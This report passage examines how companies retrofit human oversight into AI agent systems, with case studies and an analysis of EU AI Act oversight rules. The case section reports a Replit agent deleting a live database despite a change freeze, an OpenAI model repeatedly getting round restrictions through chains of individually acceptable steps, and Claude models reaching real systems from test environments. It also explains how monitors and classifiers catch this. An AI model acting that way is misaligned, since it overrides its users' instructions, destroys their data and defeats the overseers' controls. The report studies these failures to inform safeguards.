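Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the data behind the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's work. A table in one 2004 report listed nine sources, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others were made-up examples. Yet when Menzies and colleagues asked a small group of professional developers about 11 rules of thumb, the developers agreed with this one most.

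The team then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time by the minute. The logs also recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which someone removed it. Most of the projects were small, typically with six or seven people. Menzies and colleagues divided all the time spent in a removal phase by the number of defects found there, so the figure for a defect found in testing included a share of the time spent running the tests. This tends to inflate the time attributed to late defects, so the method probably biased the results toward the old claim.

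The data gave little support to the claim that errors take longer to fix the later they are found. A typical design error took 11 minutes to resolve in a design review and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, when users try out the product. The only statistically significant rise was from 8 to 24 minutes, for errors made in planning and found when developers tested individual pieces of code.

Requirements errors took 13 minutes to resolve in an early review and 33 minutes in integration testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The data are therefore consistent with a twofold or threefold increase in resolution time, but hardly with a hundredfold increase.

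Two limits matter more for the insurer. All the teams used the same disciplined method of project management, and the records stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep rises even before delivery, so their own data should have shown one too. That is a fair answer to the older studies, but it doesn't show what a change costs once customers depend on the system. Menzies and colleagues also accept that early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse.

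Adding a control is also a different task from repairing a defect, which the study defines as a change needed to make the product correct. If the insurer's engineers stop A from confusing 3 and 8, they repair a defect, and nobody else has to change anything. But a chain can lack a human checkpoint and still do exactly what its developers specified. Adding one changes what customers read on the website, how long they wait and what the handlers do, and most of that would not appear in a log of programming time. The study gives the insurer good reason to distrust anyone who quotes the factor of 100, but the insurer can't use it to work out what a checkpoint would cost.

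### Four companies that added controls

Four companies have described controls they added to systems already in use. None of these cases involved adding a human checkpoint to a business process run by a chain of agents.

| Case | Agents involved | Main control added | Does the work wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | One coding agent, according to the reports | Separate databases for development and live use | Yes, until the user publishes the change |
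| Amazon's cloud business, after December 2025 | One coding tool, according to the press; Amazon blames a user error | Peer review for access to live systems | Yes, before access |
| OpenAI, 2026 | One long-running model | A monitor that can pause a session | Only if the monitor finds a problem |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Several models, in separate incidents | A classifier that blocks an action and ends the task | No, it alerts a person after stopping |

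### Replit: a separate database within days

Replit's AI agent builds apps from customers' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent working on a test version could reach the live data.

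Replit responded by giving each app a separate development database. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* calls this a beta feature, and SaaStr says that a release a few days after the incident addressed many of its complaints. Fortune (2025) lists two further changes, better rollback and a planning mode in which customers can discuss changes without risking live code. According to HackerNoon, Replit was still working on the planning mode when the separate databases arrived. Replit's documentation now includes a choice between planning and building but gives no launch date.

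Separating the development and live databases needed few changes to customers' apps, judging by how the separation works now. According to Replit's documentation, an app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. This setting points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published app, so code that reads it can stay the same.

With this change, the agent's work no longer alters live data directly, and the customer has to publish an update before that work reaches the live app. This is a simple checkpoint, but it gives little protection to a customer who publishes without looking.

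Keeping separate development and production databases also adds work. Replit warns customers to plan carefully when an update changes the structure of the database, because a mistake can cause downtime or data loss. In December 2025, more than four months after the incident, the company moved development databases to its own infrastructure and left production databases with another supplier, Neon. The two now differ in storage limits and in how they handle connections, so a change that works in development could still fail in the live app. Replit does not give a reason for the move, which may have been unrelated to the deletion.

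None of the reports mentions Replit suspending its service during the repair. Lemkin got his data back and described the app as a demonstration, but heise online reports that he lost around 100 hours of work.

### Amazon: one confirmed rule and one disputed rule

Amazon has confirmed that it added several safeguards after an interruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. The safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Financial Times linked the interruption to an AI coding tool. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

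Whichever explanation of the interruption is right, Amazon added a human checkpoint to a process already in use. Amazon does not say when the rule took effect. It was in place when Amazon published its reply, which Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates to around 20 February 2026, so the change took less than three months. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon reports no customer inquiries about it. The company does not mention withdrawing any tool in the meantime. It also does not make clear whether a colleague reviews each change or only the request for access. If only the request is reviewed, an engineer or an agent could make many changes after a single approval.

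In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from the checkout for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI. On repairs, Amazon says in that reply only that it addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

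Other reports describe a different kind of rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme that covers about 335 systems. These reports and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the extra checks applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. But the approval rule is still unconfirmed, so it can't count as an example of a retrofit.

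If Amazon did introduce such a rule, it would have needed senior engineers with time to read other people's changes. Roytburg notes that the company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. None of the reports says how many of the people who lost those jobs could have done these reviews, or how long an approval took.

Both Amazon rules, like Microsoft's approval of releases, concern changes to software or access to it. Neither would make an individual case, such as the burst-pipe claim, wait for a person's decision.

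### OpenAI: a monitor that can pause the work

The OpenAI case involves a single model that can work on one task for hours or days. During limited internal use, it repeatedly found ways round restrictions to finish its tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, says that many existing controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions or asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These controls can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would have refused.

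OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

This resembles the escalation step in the claims chain, because a person becomes involved only when something triggers a review. OpenAI did not have to find new reviewers, since the user who set the task makes the decision. Knowing what she asked for helps her decide, but she is also waiting for the result and may be inclined to let the model continue. OpenAI publishes no figures on how often users let it continue.

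Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of the situations that had caused trouble. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may behave differently each time, so some reruns may have been easier than the originals. This is still the only one of the four records that includes a test of the new safeguards on the cases that prompted them.

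OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted. Access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, and the company had seen no serious circumvention since. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports the same events but relies on OpenAI's account. No outside customer lost a service, because only OpenAI's staff had access to the model. When they got it back, it had a monitor that OpenAI had deliberately made cautious, and the company was still reducing unnecessary interruptions when it published its account.

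A later OpenAI case involved many agents at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes more urgent work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training after the July incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. However, those agents were taking part in an evaluation, and stronger monitoring of training is very different from having a person approve one agent's work before the next agent receives it.

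### Anthropic: a month of repairs after a spring of them

Anthropic's changes in August 2026 concerned the environments where it tests and trains its models. On 30 July, it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an outside evaluator's test environment was left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

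Those checks were slow to reveal the problem. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic said the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to leave the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August. Anthropic had also paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of these had resumed by the same date, but some were still waiting for a manual review and others for a new version of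 the classifier.

Ending the task is reasonable in a test, because nobody outside the company is waiting for the result. If the insurer ended a claim that way, the customer would never receive a decision, so the insurer needs an additional mechanism for pausing claims and resuming them later.

A much larger repair had begun in April, before Anthropic knew of the incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. They reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity. Most teams had finished by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two months on this, the work took 25 person-years. The real figure could be lower, because some teams may have finished early, or higher,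 because researchers also took part.

Even this effort missed the evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it put a checkpoint before E but overlooked the nightly program that also pays claims.

In one process that Anthropic repaired in the spring, automated checks flagged faulty training environments and a person had to decide on each. As Anthropic produced more environments, faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the software and the review process, and required a new certification for every environment its staff had repaired. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Yet some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer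 than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

The repairs continued after August. In a later follow-up, Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and that it has added tests for that behaviour.

### What made a repair quick or slow

Replit could separate the databases within days because it controlled the agent, the databases and the setting that connects them. One change to that setting could cover every customer. Similarly, one change to the insurer's payment tool could cover every payment if all payments go through it. The insurer also owns the whole chain unless it hands C's work to a repair firm.

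OpenAI and Anthropic also had the advantage that they could stop their evaluations. Doing so delays research, whereas stopping the insurer's claims chain would leave customers without money. If the insurer halted payments for two weeks to install a checkpoint, 28,000 claims would build up. With 2,000 new claims arriving each day, a team that could review 2,500 a day would need 56 days to clear the backlog. The insurer would do better to build and test the checkpoint alongside the running chain, then move claims over in small groups, starting with those that can most easily wait.

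Repairs took longer when someone had to judge many items one at a time. Anthropic could install one classifier across its training environments, but on 31 August some environments were still out of use because no one had reviewed them yet. Repairs also take more steps when they involve other organisations. Anthropic had to ask every outside evaluator that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including checking that the environment is isolated before each evaluation. An insurer with a repair firm's agent in its chain would need a similar agreement before it could rely on any checkpoint inside that firm's work.

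These timings cover only installation. Amazon's peer review takes up a colleague's time for as long as the rule lasts, and OpenAI's users have to deal with each alert, but neither company reports how many hours that takes. For the insurer, ongoing staffing is probably the larger cost, because twelve or more handlers on duty every day would soon cost more than a few months of engineering.

### Why the public record is uneven

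Companies seldom announce that they have added an approval step to a product that was working well. These four cases became public because something had gone wrong or because journalists had asked about it. The changes may therefore have taken less time than usual, since managers are more likely to put a repair ahead of other work after a public failure. An insurer that only wants to be more careful may assign two engineers and schedule the work for the next quarter.

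Failed retrofits are probably missing as well. A company that added a checkpoint, found that it delayed too much work and removed it would have little reason to say so. Easy retrofits may also be missing, because nobody thought them worth a blog post. The recorded cases can't show whether more failed retrofits or more easy ones are missing.

The companies also wrote much of the record. Amazon had a reason to play down the role of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to show that their repairs worked. Their statements are still good evidence that the changes took place, especially where a company admits that something is unfinished, as Anthropic does about its paused environments.

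Companies could collect better data by extending the kind of log that Menzies and colleagues used. Developers on those projects already recorded their time for each task, so they would only need to mark the tasks that add a control. The log would also have to continue after release and include the reviewers' hours, the cases that waited and the errors that still got through. Logs from even a dozen companies could show whether a checkpoint before the payment takes less work to add than one between two agents.

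## Law and standards: when oversight must be built in

The four companies in those records added controls after something had gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires planning for human oversight before anyone puts a system into use, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A company can be both. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". The insurer developed the chain from A to E and runs it, so it is both provider and deployer.

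Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must choose the oversight measures before it sells the system or puts it into service, building some in where technically feasible and identifying others for the deployer to carry out. If the claims chain were high-risk, the pause before E would be a built-in measure, and a rule that handlers open the original form would be a measure for the deployer.

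Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An insurer that installed the pause but gave the approvals to whoever was free that day would not comply.

Neither article requires a human checkpoint in every high-risk system. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems, a supervisor with a stop button may be enough. Article 14 requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

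In other cases the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Nannini and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's actions by domain, process and type of decision, and choosing the form of oversight for each action as it comes up, using live data such as the model's confidence. The insurer could then let E make a £200 payment by itself but hold a £20,000 one.

### Standards that are still in draft

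The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to tell providers what counts as effective oversight under the EU AI Act. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not create this presumption.

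The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. The standards bodies hoped to finish it by the end of 2026, but it was a confidential working draft when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April of that year. They therefore describe its scope and infer from the Act what it would have to contain. Their analysis can't show whether the draft deals adequately with an agent that delegates to another agent.

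By early 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's AI Act, had published nothing specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that systems that delegate and act through many tools fit none of these assumptions well. The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise, but did not define the term.

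A standard would also need a way to measure oversight. The studies of reviewers did not measure how many errors a person catches in work that has passed through several agents. Without such data, a standard can require training and a stop function, but it can hardly justify a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

Work outside the EU has not filled this gap. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including multi-agent stability, interruptibility and human oversight. They say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. They also find that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of these alone can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

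That fits the insurer, which cannot inspect how a model company trained its model or how a repair firm wrote its agent's prompts. But the insurer still has to decide on each payment in the claims chain, because no other company can hold a claim before E pays it. The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, so the insurer would have to write any division of responsibility into its contracts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so the initiative alone cannot require anyone to add a checkpoint.

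### Whether the claims chain is high-risk

The Act has a closed list of high-risk uses in Annex III and a separate category for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The only insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the list. The table applies that reading to variants of the claims chain.

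| What the chain decides | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for a burst pipe | No | Home insurance is not on the list |
| Whether to pay a hospital bill under a health policy | Probably not | The draft treats checking a claim against a policy as claims management |
| What an individual pays for health insurance | Yes | This is pricing |
| Whether to offer someone life insurance | Yes | This is risk assessment |
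| Whether a household qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes, in most cases | Eligibility for such benefits is a separate entry on the list |

Article 14 therefore doesn't require the insurer to add its checkpoint. This fits the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, since the customer with the burst pipe loses nothing when the insurer pays her by mistake. A wrongful refusal could do her serious harm, but the list does not cover that in home insurance either. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation might. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and the refusal of a large claim could count as one.

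Adding a small task can change whether a system is high-risk. If a health insurer's agent B also recommended new policy terms for customers who had made expensive claims, it would be assessing risk as the European Commission defines it. That could bring the whole chain under the rules, because a system is high-risk even if the listed use is only one of its purposes.

Adding a human handler would not change the system's classification, because the draft guidelines base it on the system's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks if the system does not profile people, but requiring a person's approval is not enough to qualify.

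All of this could still change, because the guidelines are a draft. They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), companies could comment until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

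### One system or five

Suppose a health insurer uses the same design to set premiums. A reads the application, B checks the medical history, C estimates future costs, D sets the premium and E issues the policy. The insurer might argue that A is exempt because it only copies facts from a form.

The European Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines. It assesses several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. A's reading of the form affects the premium, so A is part of the system. A separate program that files the finished application would probably not be part of the system, because nothing it produces affects the decision.

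Cases between these two will be harder. The same draft says that companies and authorities have to decide case by case whether they are dealing with one system or two, based on the components, their functions and the connections between them.

Treating the chain as one system also doesn't settle who is responsible when another company supplies C. Under Article 25, that company and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Under the Omnibus, breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. Such an agreement could require the supplier to disclose far more than the Agent2Agent protocol requires. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25.

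### The cut-off date for older systems

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed to make the start depend on when standards and guidance became available, but that the EU's legislators chose fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before the oversight standard is ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

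Article 111 exempts high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, apply regardless of a system's age. A health insurer that starts its pricing chain on 1 December 2027 would avoid the high-risk duties that a competitor starting an identical chain two days later would have to meet in full. The draft guidelines, which date from May, still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

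Systems intended for public authorities are exempt only temporarily. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, 32 months after the duties begin for new systems, whether or not the design changes. A benefits agency that starts using a chain of agents in 2027 will therefore have to retrofit any missing oversight by that date.

The exemption also extends to later units of the same type and model, because the European Union states in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the date of the first unit counts for all of them. A supplier that sells a pricing chain to one insurer in November 2027 could still sell the same design to others in 2030 under the exemption.

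### Whether a new checkpoint is a significant change

Article 111 does not define "significant change", but Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

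The definition fits older systems badly. An exempt system never had to go through a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes its provider had foreseen. It's also unclear whether a change that only improves compliance "affects" it. The recital to the Omnibus leaves the status of small changes unclear, because it first says that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", then that a significant change ends it.

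The table shows possible arguments about a health insurer that changes an exempt pricing chain in 2028. These arguments are inferences from the definition.

| Change | Reason to call it significant | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before E issues the policy | It changes who makes the final decision | The purpose and the agents stay the same, and oversight improves |
| Pause between B and C, with corrections by a person | It changes the order of work and what C receives | The purpose stays the same |
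| A second agent that checks A's reading | It adds a model with errors of its own | It does the same task again |
| A new agent that decides whom to insure | It adds a new purpose | Hardly any |
| A newer model in all five agents | It can change every output | The purpose and the layout stay the same |

Approval before E has the strongest case for staying exempt, and the new agent that selects customers has the weakest. The other three could be judged exempt or not. CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was working on guidelines on substantial modification. For credit scoring, the European Commission already refers banks to the definition of a material change in banking rules, but the draft contains no such test for insurers.

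Chains of agents can also change without being redesigned, for example when they adapt to feedback or accumulate memory. Nannini and colleagues consider distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification one of the main problems for agents. They conclude that a high-risk system whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

A company that builds a new high-risk chain can avoid some of this uncertainty. If its first conformity assessment provides for adding a pause between B and C later, the addition should not count as a substantial modification, because the provider planned it. This gives companies a legal reason to design places for checkpoints early, even if they don't use them at first.

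### Two readings of the exemption

The exemption spares companies from rebuilding systems that were lawful when they launched them. Adding a checkpoint can mean changing prompts, deadlines and other programs that depend on the chain, and human oversight is only one of the high-risk requirements. Without the exemption, a company might also have to document design decisions that nobody recorded at the time. A supplier with dozens of customers would have to do this for a product that it may soon replace.

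Critics say the delay and Article 111 together reward companies for launching systems early and changing them little. According to the website Agent Liability EU, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination "a loophole". The delay gives companies 16 more months to put listed systems into service under the old rules. Nobody can yet know how many will rush to launch because of it.

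The second part of the criticism, that companies may avoid changes, seems more serious for human oversight. If approval before E counted as a significant change, a health insurer that voluntarily added it in 2028 would have to bring its whole pricing chain into line with the Act, while one that left the chain without any human approval would have no new duties. The final guidelines could remove this incentive by stating that a change that only adds human oversight is not significant. Owners of older systems could then make them safer without losing the exemption.

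How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on model updates. When a supplier retires a model, any chain that runs on it has to move to another. If that move counts as significant, many exemptions will end within a few years. Otherwise, a chain from 2027 could run on a succession of new models and still be exempt in 2035.

Until the guidelines settle these points, a health insurer with a pricing chain has good reason to add its checkpoint before 2 December 2027, because only changes made on or after that date can end the exemption. The home insurer has no such deadline. On the Commission's draft reading, its claims chain is not high-risk, so the insurer can add approval before E at any time without taking on the high-risk duties.
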